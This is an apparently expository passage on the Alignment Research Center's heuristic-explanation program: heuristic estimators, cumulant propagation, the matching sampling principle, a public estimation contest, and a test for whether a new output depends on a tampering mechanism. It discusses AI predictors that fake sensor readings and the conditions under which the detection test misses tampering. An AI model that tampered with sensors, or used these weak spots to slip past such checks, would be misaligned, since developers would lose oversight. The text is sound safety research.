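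Some procedures of this kind are unreasonable. For example, one could accept only proofs that X lies between two bounds, and return the midpoint of the tightest bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. This procedure gives each of the four possible combinations of values a probability of 1/2. These probabilities add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one of the combinations must hold.

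To exclude such procedures, Christiano and colleagues propose six coherence conditions:

- Constants: G(c|π) = c. The estimate of a number that is written out is that number.
- Linearity: G(aX + bY|π) = a·G(X|π) + b·G(Y|π). The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates.
- Respect for proofs: if π contains a proof that X ≥ 0, in a suitable form, then G(X|π) ≥ 0, whatever else π contains.
- Irrelevant arguments: if an argument π* has no bearing on X, then G(X|π, π*) = G(X|π).
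- Repetition and order: if π and π′ contain the same arguments, then G(X|π) = G(X|π′), even if one set repeats or rearranges them.
- Presumption of independence: if nothing in π suggests that X and Y are related, then G(XY|π) = G(X|π) × G(Y|π).

The conditions on irrelevant arguments and independence are informal, since "bearing" and "suggests" have no exact definition. No one has shown that the six conditions contradict one another, but in 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met them all. Eric Neyman later described an algorithm for logical circuits that satisfies linearity and respects proofs, but uninformative arguments can change its answers. ARC tried to build an estimator around the presumption of independence and found that this presumption is hard to combine with respect for proofs.

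### From two coins to covariance propagation

Suppose we toss two fair coins. Let A be 1 if both land heads and 0 otherwise, and let B be 1 if at least one lands heads and 0 otherwise. The average of A is 1/4 and the average of B is 3/4, so presuming independence gives a probability of 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 that A and B are both 1. The correct probability is 1/4, because whenever both coins land heads, at least one does.

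The missing quantity is the covariance, which measures how far two numbers rise and fall together:

Cov(A, B) = E[AB] − E[A]·E[B],

where E stands for the average. Here it is 1/16, and an argument that supplies it corrects the estimate to 3/16 + 1/16 = 1/4.

The argument doesn't need the answer in advance, because it can derive the covariance from the coins. Let X be 1 if the first coin lands heads and Y be 1 if the second does. Then A = XY and B = X + Y − XY, which gives

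Cov(A, B) = Cov(A, X) + Cov(A, Y) − Var(A) = 1/8 + 1/8 − 3/16 = 1/16,

where Var(A), the variance, is the covariance of A with itself. The derivation also explains the correction, since it traces the relationship between A and B to the coins they share.

Covariance propagation applies this method to any calculation made up of additions and multiplications. It goes through the calculation in order, and records each new quantity's average and its covariances with earlier quantities. Additions introduce no new error. Multiplications do, because the covariance of XY with a third quantity W depends on how all three vary together, which the method doesn't record. It therefore presumes that there is no three-way relationship, and uses

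Cov(XY, W) = E[X]·Cov(Y, W) + E[Y]·Cov(X, W).

In a faster version, the heuristic argument π is a list of the pairs whose covariances are worth recording, and the method treats all other covariances as zero.

### Cumulants, and how the method breaks down

Some relationships don't show up in any pair. Let X and Y each be +1 or −1, depending on separate coin tosses, and let Z = XY. Any two of the three are independent, so every covariance is zero, but the product XYZ is always 1. Cumulants capture such relationships. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the covariances. The third-order cumulant is the part of E[XYZ] that the averages and covariances leave unexplained:

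κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

In the example, it equals 1. Higher-order cumulants do the same for larger groups. For quantities that jointly follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), all cumulants above the second order are zero. Cumulant propagation records cumulants up to some order, or those on a list, and sets the rest to zero.

This is the simple formalization that Christiano and colleagues present and then reject. It meets every condition on their list except respect for proofs, because it can estimate that the average of a square is negative. Suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The covariance of X with Y is 0.9, as is that of Y with Z, and nobody has recorded the covariance of X with Z. The method sets it to zero and calculates

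E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2.

A square can't be negative. If X closely follows Y and Y closely follows Z, then X and Z can't be unrelated. A better default for the missing covariance would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the estimate 0.42.

Raising every negative estimate to zero would make the estimates consistent with the proof, but it would discard information about the answer from the recorded covariances, and a simple version of it would violate linearity. Recording all the covariances solves the problem for pairs with a tolerable amount of computation. The same failure reappears among higher-order cumulants, where Christiano and colleagues know of no fix that avoids an exponential amount of computation.

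### Following cumulants through a network

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) shifted toward a more concrete goal. Its *Competing with sampling* describes this goal as outperforming random sampling at understanding network outputs. Progress is easier to measure because researchers can compare the errors of two methods that use the same amount of computation, without first agreeing on what makes an estimator coherent.

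Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, pursued the goal with an algorithm called cumulant propagation. It estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple type of network, over inputs drawn from a bell curve. Each layer of an MLP multiplies a list of n numbers by a grid of weights, where n is the network's width, and then applies a fixed function to each result. The function is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Wu and colleagues set the weights at random and gave them to the algorithm, which never runs the network on an input.

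The algorithm begins with the cumulants of the inputs, which have average 0, variance 1, and all other cumulants 0. Multiplying by weights is easy to follow because each new number is a weighted sum of old ones, and the cumulants of weighted sums follow an exact rule. The ReLU is harder because its average output depends on the whole shape of the input's distribution. For example, if the input follows a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1, the average output is about 0.4, but a method that recorded only averages would put it at 0. The algorithm approximates the ReLU by a series of polynomials, uses the series to calculate new cumulants up to a chosen order K, and drops the rest. It does this at every layer, and the averages at the last layer are its estimate.

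The errors therefore come from the fixed functions and carry through to later layers. They stay small if different neurons are only weakly related. In a random network of large width n, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so the dropped terms shrink quickly as n grows. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink, so the algorithm needs a separate, more exact calculation for terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. When Wu and colleagues removed this calculation and a related correction, the error stopped falling with width.

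With both in place, they proved that the average squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ for networks of a fixed depth. If the required accuracy is high enough, the best version of the algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof assumes that the fixed functions are polynomials, but the experiments used ReLUs. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. In narrow networks, recording higher-order cumulants can also make the estimate worse. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, relative to the natural variation of the outputs, the error grows no faster than (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers.

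They also estimated the probability that an output would exceed a high threshold. Sampling is worse than guessing zero when an event is rarer than one in the number of samples. With about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples takes, cumulant propagation had a typical error of less than 30 percent on events a hundred times rarer than one in 5,695.

These results make it plausible that a deductive method can compete with sampling on a particular network, but only if the network's weights are random. Training adjusts the weights so that the neurons work together, and a default of zero leaves out the relationships this creates. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because their guarantees stop holding as the weights become less random. They suggest treating trained weights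 as the sum of a structured part and a random part, which would probably require a record of how training proceeded.

### Errors that nobody could have predicted

Cumulant propagation can combine two arguments by merging their lists of relationships into one, but it is unclear how to combine arguments in general into a single estimate. In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues looked for guidance in the forecasting principle that someone who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it today. Likewise, a heuristic estimator's errors should not be predictable from the arguments it already has.

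One way to express this is a condition called iterated estimation. If Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a part of it, then

G(G(Y|Π)|Π′) = G(Y|Π′).

In the sum-of-digits example, the estimate after the first argument is 90.5. If the estimator then has to estimate its output after the second argument, without working through that argument, it should return 90.5, even though the next output turns out to be 90.

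A companion condition, error orthogonality, rules out subtler patterns. If Π₁ and Π₂ are both parts of Π, it requires

G((Y − G(Y|Π)) × G(X|Π₁)|Π₂) = 0.

The first factor is the error that remains in the estimate of Y after all the arguments in Π are used. The second is an estimate of another quantity, X, based on arguments also in Π. If the two factors tended to rise and fall together, adding a multiple of the second to the estimate of Y would improve it, and a good estimator would already include that correction.

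Both conditions are awkward to use because they require the estimator to estimate its own output. A badly designed estimator might satisfy iterated estimation with a special rule that detects expressions of the form G(Y|Π) and returns G(Y|Π′). The conditions also give little guidance on how the estimator should behave on simple expressions, which is where its designer needs help.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried an outside standard, which they call accuracy. They choose a distribution D of similar problems and a simple predictor X, and require that

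E[(Y − G(Y|Π)) × X] = 0,

where E is now a real average over the problems in D. If X is always 1, this means that overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

This standard caused difficulties even on simple problems. One was combining two partial estimates of the expected product of several related bell-curve variables. The obvious method is linear regression, which gives each estimate a weight. But finding the exact weights can be as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle, for which nobody knows an efficient method. Approximate weights are easier to find if the estimates don't overlap too much.

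The other problem concerned the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate it, we choose one entry from each row and column, multiply them together, and add up the products for all possible choices. The row totals, the column totals and the grand total each give a quick estimate. Linear regression can combine the three estimates accurately. But it gives a negative number for a three-by-three table with a single 1 and eight 0s, and a table without negative entries cannot have a negative permanent. Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the grand-total estimate gives 0 for the same table, which is correct. This combination has a natural justification and never gives a negative answer for tables without negative entries, but it fails the accuracy condition.

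The choice of D is also arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues consider this perhaps the greatest limitation. An estimate should depend on the available arguments, not on which other problems someone chose to average over. They rejected accuracy, and the Alignment Research Center's *Research update* on the paper leaves open how to formalize the principle. Christiano and colleagues still find it plausible that some further condition, together with linearity and respect for proofs, would single out reasonable estimators. Without such a condition, a person must judge whether an argument is relevant and whether two quantities seem related, and ARC wanted a formal system to replace those judgments.

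### Cherry-picked arguments

Valid arguments can mislead even an ideal estimator. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and we want to estimate their sum. The initial estimate is 0. Someone proves that A = 1, which raises the estimate to 1, but B and C both turn out to be −1, so the true sum is −1 and the proof has made the estimate worse. This is why Christiano and colleagues did not make steady improvement one of their conditions. This happened by bad luck, but someone could also mislead the estimator on purpose. If a sum has fifty terms of +1 and fifty of −1, a person who reveals only the positive terms can push the estimate to 50 when the true sum is 0.

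More arguments do not always solve the problem. In some infinite sums, the positive and negative terms balance to a finite total, but the positive terms alone add up to infinity. Someone can always raise the estimate by revealing more positive terms or lower it by revealing more negative ones. Letting two opponents take turns does not fix this. Suppose a third of the terms contribute +2, before any scaling, and the rest contribute −1. The terms balance on average, but each argument for a high total moves the estimate twice as far as each argument for a low one, so the debate can drive the estimate up without limit. Christiano and colleagues found that an estimate may never settle even if there is a proof that the quantity lies between fixed bounds.

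A person who suspected cherry-picking would ask who chose the arguments and why, but a heuristic estimator's output doesn't depend on where its arguments came from. Christiano and colleagues believe that the worst failures occur only with badly behaved quantities like these sums. They write that similar failures with ordinary quantities would call the whole project into question.

Cherry-picking matters for AI because nobody will write an explanation of a large network by hand. A computer will have to search for one, and a search for arguments that make good behavior look expected is one-sided. ARC's later standard for judging explanations penalizes an argument for each computation it includes, which favors short explanations over long, selective lists. This penalty may help a search find better arguments, but it would not stop a cherry-picked argument from misleading the estimator.

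### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, proposed a different notion of explanation called causal scrubbing. It treats an explanation as a hypothesis about which parts of a network matter for a behavior and what information each part carries. To test the hypothesis, researchers run the network on one input and replace activations with those from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this should make no difference. The hypothesis passes if the network performs as well as before, while a drop in performance means that the hypothesis left out something important.

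Scrubbing resembles ARC's approach because replacing activations at random has much the same effect as presuming independence. In the two-coin example, suppose a hypothesis treats A, "both heads", and B, "at least one head", as unrelated. Scrubbing would take A from one pair of tosses and B from another, so both would be 1 in only 3/16 of cases instead of 1/4. The drop shows that the hypothesis has missed a relationship between A and B. A better hypothesis restores the relationships that matter.

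Causal scrubbing measures its result by sampling. It can show that a behavior survives when certain parts of the network are left alone and the rest are replaced, without showing why those parts produce it. For example, the hypothesis that every detail of the network matters passes perfectly because it allows no replacements, but it doesn't explain the behavior. A heuristic argument would have to derive the behavior from the weights. However, researchers can already use causal scrubbing on trained networks, whereas ARC has yet to find a general heuristic estimator.

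## When an explanation is good enough

Developers learn little from comparing a new output with the training explanation if the explanation misses most of the mechanism. If an explanation of the vault's predictor covered the door but not the guards or the lighting, many harmless outputs would depend on something it omits, and the check would raise many false alarms. ARC has proposed two standards for a good enough explanation. Surprise accounting (2024) scores the explanation itself, while the matching sampling principle (2025) scores the estimates that the explanation makes possible.

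### Surprise accounting

Surprise accounting adapts an idea from proofs, which trade length against the quality of the bound they establish. Checking every possible input to a small network proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is very long. A one-line proof can show only that the accuracy is at least 0 percent. The proofs that offer insight lie between these extremes, because they use the network's structure to establish a good bound briefly. ARC wanted a similar trade-off for heuristic arguments, with both sides measured in the same unit.

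That unit is the bit. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten heads in a row carry 10. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the formula

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation.

The explanation's surprise is the number of bits needed to specify the features it relies on, since those features could have been different.

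Suppose a network answers 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If we know nothing about the network, each correct answer is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit, so the total is 100 bits. Now suppose we have a 20-bit explanation under which each answer is 96.6 percent likely to be correct. The surprise of the 100 answers falls to 5 bits, and adding the length of the explanation gives a total of 25. An explanation that simply listed the 100 answers would remove all the surprise but take 100 bits to state, so the total would still be 100.

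ARC's own example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit has two halves, which read the same inputs, and a final gate that combines them. The other gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Each row of this table adds a feature to the explanation above it:

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits left over | Total |
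|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing the gate removes more than half of the surprise. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates raises the probability only to 78 percent, which reduces the surprise by barely more than the 15 bits needed to describe the pattern. But together with the last pattern, it shows that one half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the other, and an OR of two opposites is always TRUE. An automated search that kept only features with a large immediate benefit might therefore discard the NOT pattern and never find the full explanation.

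To judge whether a better explanation could exist, ARC suggests comparing the explanation's total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behavior. The circuit's designer chose one half at random, which left 22 choices in the other half and the choice of the final gate, all of which had to come out one way. That makes 23 bits of selection, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation. The same comparison for a trained network would require an account of how training selected the weights, and ARC expects to have to build the explanation while the network trains. If the network has only memorized some facts, a lookup table may be the best explanation available, and it would be good enough under surprise accounting.

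The bit counts depend on what else the circuit could have been. Identifying the final gate takes 1 bit if it had to be either an AND or an OR, but 4 bits if it could have been any of the 16 possible two-input gates. This choice of alternatives is arbitrary, which has kept surprise accounting from becoming fully formal.

### The matching sampling principle

Surprise accounting can rank explanations, but it didn't give ARC a target for its estimates. Random sampling provides one. If we average a network's outputs on N random inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the outputs divided by N. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimate, derived from the network's structure, can be at least as accurate for the same amount of computation.

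The Alignment Research Center's exact statement concerns a network with weights θ that takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x. For example, c could be a plan for the vault and x the circumstances in which the vault carries it out. The principle holds that every type of network has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π not much longer than θ itself, such that for every N:

- G takes about as long as N runs of the network.
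- On average over random contexts, G's squared error is at most 1/N times the variance of the output over x.
- G is mechanistic.

The contexts prevent π from simply listing the answers. If G had to estimate only one number, π could just contain that number. With many possible contexts, a short π can't list every answer, so it has to describe something about the network that helps G estimate most of them.

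ARC believes this because it thinks a network can't differ from a sensible default estimate for no reason. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits and should, by a simple argument, output 1 half the time, but it actually does so 49 percent of the time. Across 2¹⁰⁰ unrelated inputs, that gap would be far too large to be chance. Two parts of the circuit might reuse the same inputs, in which case π can include that fact. Or only the first 10 bits might affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. Then π only has to specify which bits matter, and G can use its running time to check the combinations.

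This second circuit also shows why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. If G has time to check only 512 of the combinations, it must treat the rest as evenly split, which reduces its squared error only to about a quarter of sampling's. When a network has more structure, the advantage can be much larger. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

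ARC hoped to prove that mechanistic estimates can always do at least slightly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling shrinks like 1/N, where N is the number of samples, so its sum over all N is infinite. ARC's stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always keeps this sum finite. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that this is possible for several problems, including estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model, used in a collaboration with ARC, found and proved a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample does not refute the original principle, which only requires mechanistic estimates to match sampling.

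Even if the principle is true and a good explanation exists, people may not be able to find it. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version, in which a second algorithm monitors a network's training and produces the explanation in about the time that training takes. If this version is true, explaining a model would roughly double the computation needed to make it.

### What a mechanistic estimate may not assume

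ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, says that a mechanistic estimator may never assume that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. This applies to the network's parts as well as to the whole. If two neurons rise and fall together on 100 samples, the estimator may not assume from this that they do so in general.

As an example, Winer asks how many numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if odd, and let S be the average of λ(i) over all these numbers. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find that 520 have an even number of prime factors and 480 have an odd number, so their λ values add up to 40. A sampling estimate divides this sum by the 1,000 numbers checked, which gives S ≈ 0.04. For a mechanistic estimate, we presume that unchecked values are equally likely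 to be +1 or −1 and are unrelated to the checked ones, so we divide the sum by 2³⁰ instead and get S ≈ 0.00000004.

The mechanistic estimate is more accurate here. If λ behaves like a series of coin tosses, S is typically about 0.00003 from zero, whereas an average of 1,000 samples is typically off by about 0.03. The 1,000 numbers may be chosen at random in both methods, because the prohibition covers only the conclusions drawn from them.

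But the mechanistic estimate would be very inaccurate if its presumptions were false. If nearly every number had an odd count, the estimate would still be almost zero after 1,000 checks. ARC claims that some argument would then explain the imbalance, and that adding that argument to the estimator would correct the estimate. Winer wrote in June 2026 that mathematicians could prove the even split but not the independence, which would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

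Wu and colleagues point out that the principle would let someone estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strategies in the networks' weights.

### Results with random weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) began with problems in which every parameter is random. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* deals with averages of long products. One example is the fraction of a sphere that lies on the chosen side of each of k random planes through its center. Each plane contributes a factor of 1 if a point is on the chosen side and 0 if it is not, so the fraction is the average of the product over all points on the sphere. Counting the solutions to a random logic puzzle has the same form, with one factor for each clause.

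ARC's method multiplies in one factor at a time. The running product would soon become too complicated to store, so after each step the method simplifies it, keeping the information most likely to matter for the remaining factors. On the sphere and the logic puzzles, the method roughly matches or beats sampling, ignoring logarithmic factors. It is further behind sampling on the permanents of random tables of 0s and 1s.

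The strongest result is still for multilayer perceptrons, where Wu and colleagues' method needs fewer steps than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. In a network of width n, sampling needs about n²/ε² steps to reach a squared error of ε². Cumulant propagation needs about as many, but storing the cumulants in a compressed form reduces this to about n/ε², as long as ε² is no larger than about 1/n².

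Wu and colleagues checked their estimates against averages of about 17 billion samples per network. They also tried spreading the sample inputs more evenly than chance would, a standard way to improve sampling. This reduced the error by a factor of 1 to 10, much less than cumulant propagation did in networks with two or four hidden layers. These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time. Minor steps take up most of the code's running time, but Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this.

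Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as a network's depth grows without limit, or as the required error shrinks toward zero in a network of fixed width.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) launched a public contest on the problem of depth with AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning competitions. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC conceded that its methods break down in deep networks. It allowed any method, including sampling, but strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

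Each contestant submitted a program that took the weights of a random network and estimated the average output of every neuron in the last layer. According to AIcrowd, the score was the squared error multiplied by the fraction of the allowed compute the program used, with a minimum multiplier of one half so that inaccurate programs couldn't win by using very little compute. The final ranking used networks that contestants had never seen. The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) offered another $30,000 for methods that improved understanding, with a preference for mechanistic ideas over sampling and finely tuned constants.

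The warm-up networks were 256 neurons wide and had 8 hidden layers. For Phase 1, the organizers raised the depth to 32 layers and the budget in proportion, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). Sampling did better than ARC had expected, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reported that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of it. The organizers made the Phase 2 networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. They closed submissions on October 17.

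Contestants worked out much of what had gone wrong. In a cumulant method, each layer's approximation error passes to the next layer at nearly full strength, so errors accumulate. An early version of *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32. Greater width helps, as the theory predicts. The census compares a simple analytic method with ordinary sampling and finds that sampling overtook the analytic method before 24 layers at width 64, but not until at least 48 layers at width 1,024. At the Phase 1 size, the two performed about equally.

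Several of the best published entries ran the network on a fixed set of inputs, chosen to cover all directions evenly. One of them, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), scored 4.2 times better than the ordinary sampling reference with a set that did not depend on the network's weights. Such a method is deterministic but not mechanistic, because it relies on the tested inputs being representative of all the others.

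Mechanistic methods improved. According to jamesrahenry, Team Puffi found a way to compress the fourth-order relationships among neurons. Its estimator had 48 percent less error than ARC's fourth-order method and used about 1/200 of the computation, but its error was still nearly eight times that of the fixed-input methods. The team also used a mechanistic estimate of a middle layer to correct a sampling method, which reduced the error by 18 percent. After the organizers removed two anomalous scores, the leading Phase 1 entry had about a fifth of the error of the fixed-input methods. Its author had not published an explanation by the time of the August survey, so it was unclear whether the entry was mechanistic.

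The Phase 1 results count against ARC's expectation that mechanistic methods would win, but they do not refute the matching sampling principle. The principle is that a suitable estimator exists, not that people can find it within six weeks. The results do show that no published mechanistic method could beat good sampling in a deep, fairly narrow network, even with random weights, where the problem should be easiest.

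### From random networks to single outputs

A network with random weights has no learned structure, so the estimator needs no explanation and π is empty. The successes described above therefore test the estimator's defaults, not whether a short explanation can capture what training adds. They are still a necessary first step, because training usually starts from random weights. ARC hopes to begin with an estimator that works on random networks and adapt it as each training step changes the network.

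Even if the principle holds for trained networks, accuracy on average is not enough to check a single output. In the vault example, suppose a score between 0 and 1 measures how safe the diamond appears. In one training case in a million, the door fails but a guard stops the thief, so the score is 1. An explanation that leaves out the guard predicts a score of 0.1 for this case, which lowers its estimate of the average by only 0.0000009. If scores typically vary by about 0.3, the average of a million samples is off by about 0.0003, hundreds of times more. The explanation therefore estimates the average at least as accurately as sampling does, yet it would make the check raise a false alarm whenever a guard saved the diamond. Detecting the omission by comparison with sampling would take more than 100 billion samples.

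An average can also be right because errors cancel. An explanation might attribute too much to the door and too little to the lighting, and the total would still be correct. Using many contexts makes this less likely, but the principle still allows large errors in a few of them. ARC can't demand accuracy in every context, because a context could contain an arbitrary computer program that an explanation written in advance wouldn't cover. And a search procedure picked the plans that most need checking from a great many candidates because their forecast footage looked good, so they are not random contexts.

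Surprise accounting is stricter in one respect, since it counts the surprise of each training case separately, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel. But it can also favor leaving out the guard. If the explanation without the guard gives that one case a probability of 1 in 1,000, the omission adds about 10 bits of surprise. If describing the guard takes 30 bits, the explanation without it has the lower total.

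An accurate average is more useful for ARC's current main plan, which is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train the model to lower that estimate. Developers can do this without knowing why any particular output looks good, as long as they can reliably recognize a catastrophe. If the model can fool the system meant to recognize catastrophes, developers again have to ask whether a single reassuring output arose for the normal reason.

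## Testing a new output against the training explanation

Checking whether the training explanation covers a new forecast of a safe-looking diamond may not be enough, because a thorough explanation might cover tampering as well as the ordinary mechanisms. ARC points out that tampering can have a small probability on the training distribution even if no training example contains it, and the best explanation of the predictor's behavior would then include it. The test therefore has to detect outputs that depend on a bad part of the explanation, even though nobody knows which parts are bad.

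### The procedure

Christiano described a test in an appendix to ARC's 2022 post. It is easiest to follow if the diamond can appear safe for N separate reasons, only one of which operates in any given case. Let pₖ be the probability that the diamond appears safe for reason k, and let P be the sum of all N probabilities. The steps are:

1. Explain the behavior on the training set, which gives the list of reasons and their probabilities.
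2. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of the behavior that bad reasons could account for.
3. Call a set of reasons S plausibly good if it still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behavior, that is, if the probabilities in S add up to at least (1 − ε)P.
4. For a new output x, work out how much of it each plausibly good set accounts for. The score of x is the smallest of these amounts.
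5. Flag x if its score is low.

A planner would then choose only plans that make the diamond appear safe and have a high score.

The test uses the smallest amount because developers don't know which plausibly good set is the right one. They know only that the bad reasons together account for less than ε of the behavior, so the good reasons account for more than 1 − ε. The set of all good reasons is therefore one of the plausibly good sets. If an output arises entirely from a bad reason, this set accounts for none of it, and the score is 0. In this simple setting, the test can't miss tampering as long as ε is large enough.

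For a general heuristic explanation π, Christiano replaces the sets of reasons with sub-explanations, which keep only some of the mechanisms in π. The rest of the procedure is the same.

### An example with three reasons

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the diamond appears safe in training for one of three reasons: nobody tries to steal it (a share of 0.600), the door stops a thief (0.395), or someone tampers with the cameras (0.005). In a real network, developers might know the three shares without being able to tell that one of the mechanisms is tampering.

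| Reasons kept | Share of the training behavior | Plausibly good? |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt, door, tampering | 1.000 | Yes |
| No attempt, door | 0.995 | Yes |
| No attempt, tampering | 0.605 | No |
| Door, tampering | 0.400 | No |
| Any one reason alone | 0.600 at most | No |

Suppose a new plan makes the diamond appear safe by tampering with the cameras. The set containing only "no attempt" and "door" is plausibly good but accounts for none of this output, so the score is 0 and the test flags the plan. If the door stops a thief instead, both plausibly good sets include the door, so the score is 1 and the plan passes. No one needs to label the door as harmless, because it accounts for too much of the training behavior to be one of the bad reasons.

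If developers had set ε at 0.004, a plausibly good set would have to account for at least 0.996 of the behavior. Without tampering, the list accounts for only 0.995, so the full list would be the only plausibly good set, and tampering would pass with a perfect score. Nothing would alert the developers to this mistake. The procedure therefore needs a reliable upper limit on tampering in the training set.

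### Harmless reasons that are rare

Suppose instead that the door stops the thief in only 0.387 of the cases and a guard stops him in another 0.008. A list of reasons that omits the guard still covers 0.992 of the cases, so it is plausibly good. Under that list, a new plan in which a guard saves the diamond scores 0, and the test flags it just as it flags tampering. When the reasons are separate, this happens to every reason that accounts for ε or less of the behavior.

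A smaller ε, such as 0.006, would solve the problem here. A plausibly good set would then have to account for at least 0.994, so it could leave out tampering but not the guard. This works only because tampering's share is smaller than the guard's. If the guard's share were 0.003, any ε large enough to catch tampering would also flag the guard.

ARC gives a more extreme example, in which ε is one in a billion and the diamond's steady appearance depends on a billion equally important mechanisms. Each mechanism's share equals ε, so when the diamond appears safe because of any one of them, the test can't distinguish that mechanism from tampering. The test would therefore flag every ordinary forecast.

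ARC considers these false alarms mild and manageable. It suggests making ε smaller, which requires a cleaner training set, or having the AI propose a range of plans that rely on the various mechanisms in roughly the usual proportions. Developers could presumably score the whole range together. Dropping any single mechanism would remove only a billionth of the effect, while a range of plans that all relied on tampering would still score 0. But a search for the best plan usually returns one plan, and if the easiest way to protect the diamond depends on a rare mechanism, the search will keep returning plans that use that mechanism.

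Xu described a simpler check in the interview with Filan (2023). Developers would list every mechanism that operated in training and flag any output produced by a different one. People would inspect each flagged output and, if it was harmless, add its mechanism to the list. Xu argued that with a million training cases, about one in a million new cases should raise a false alarm, as long as they come from the same distribution. A mechanism much more common than that would already have appeared in training.

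The argument works for a single mechanism but not for a large number of rare ones. If there were a billion equally common mechanisms, a million training cases would reveal only about a thousandth of them, and nearly every new case would raise an alarm. The list would also include any tampering that occurred in training, whereas Christiano's procedure allows for a little tampering there. Both checks have a more serious problem with situations that never arose in training, such as an AI's first defense against a new kind of robber.

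### Why a sub-explanation can't be a classifier

ARC says the procedure depends crucially on which sub-explanations it allows. Dropping a mechanism has to be like removing a term from a sum. If we remove the door from the explanation, we can no longer explain any case in which the door stopped a thief, so we can't remove it for just one suspicious case.

Suppose we could instead train a classifier to divide individual cases into "explained" and "unexplained" however we liked. For any new output, some classifier would mark that output as unexplained and almost everything in training as explained. That classifier would count as plausibly good because it explains more than 1 − ε of the training behavior, but it would explain none of the new output. Every output would therefore score 0, and the test would flag them all.

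Between these extremes, the result depends on how finely the explanation divides the behavior. A plan that relies on the guard passes if the explanation has a single term for "something stops the thief", with a share of 0.395, but fails if the explanation lists the guard separately. A term that is too broad is more dangerous because it can let tampering pass. "The picture stays the same from frame to frame", for example, covers both an untouched diamond and a doctored recording. The procedure takes the division as given. To justify a division, ARC would need a theory of explanation that puts two cases under the same term when the network handles them in the same way.

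### Mechanisms that interact

Real explanations don't divide into separate reasons whose shares add up. Xu illustrated this to Filan with a camera and a scale that each report whether the diamond is present. It is present half the time, so each sensor reports it about half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would report the diamond 25 percent of the time, but they both report it about 50 percent of the time because its presence affects both.

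Each sensor also has occasional faults that make it report a diamond when there is none. Suppose that simultaneous faults account for one in a thousand of the training cases in which both sensors report a diamond. An explanation based on the assumption that simultaneous faults never happen would still account for 99.9 percent of those cases. Now suppose that a plan deliberately causes both faults at once. The same explanation would not account for this output at all. Xu takes such a mismatch as a sign that the sensors agree for a different reason than in training.

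The sub-explanation in this example can keep the camera's faults and the scale's faults and drop only the interaction between them. This fits covariance propagation, where a sub-explanation would keep some of the recorded covariances and set the others to zero. In 2022, ARC was trying to solve the problem for models in which covariance propagation correctly predicts how much the output varies in training.

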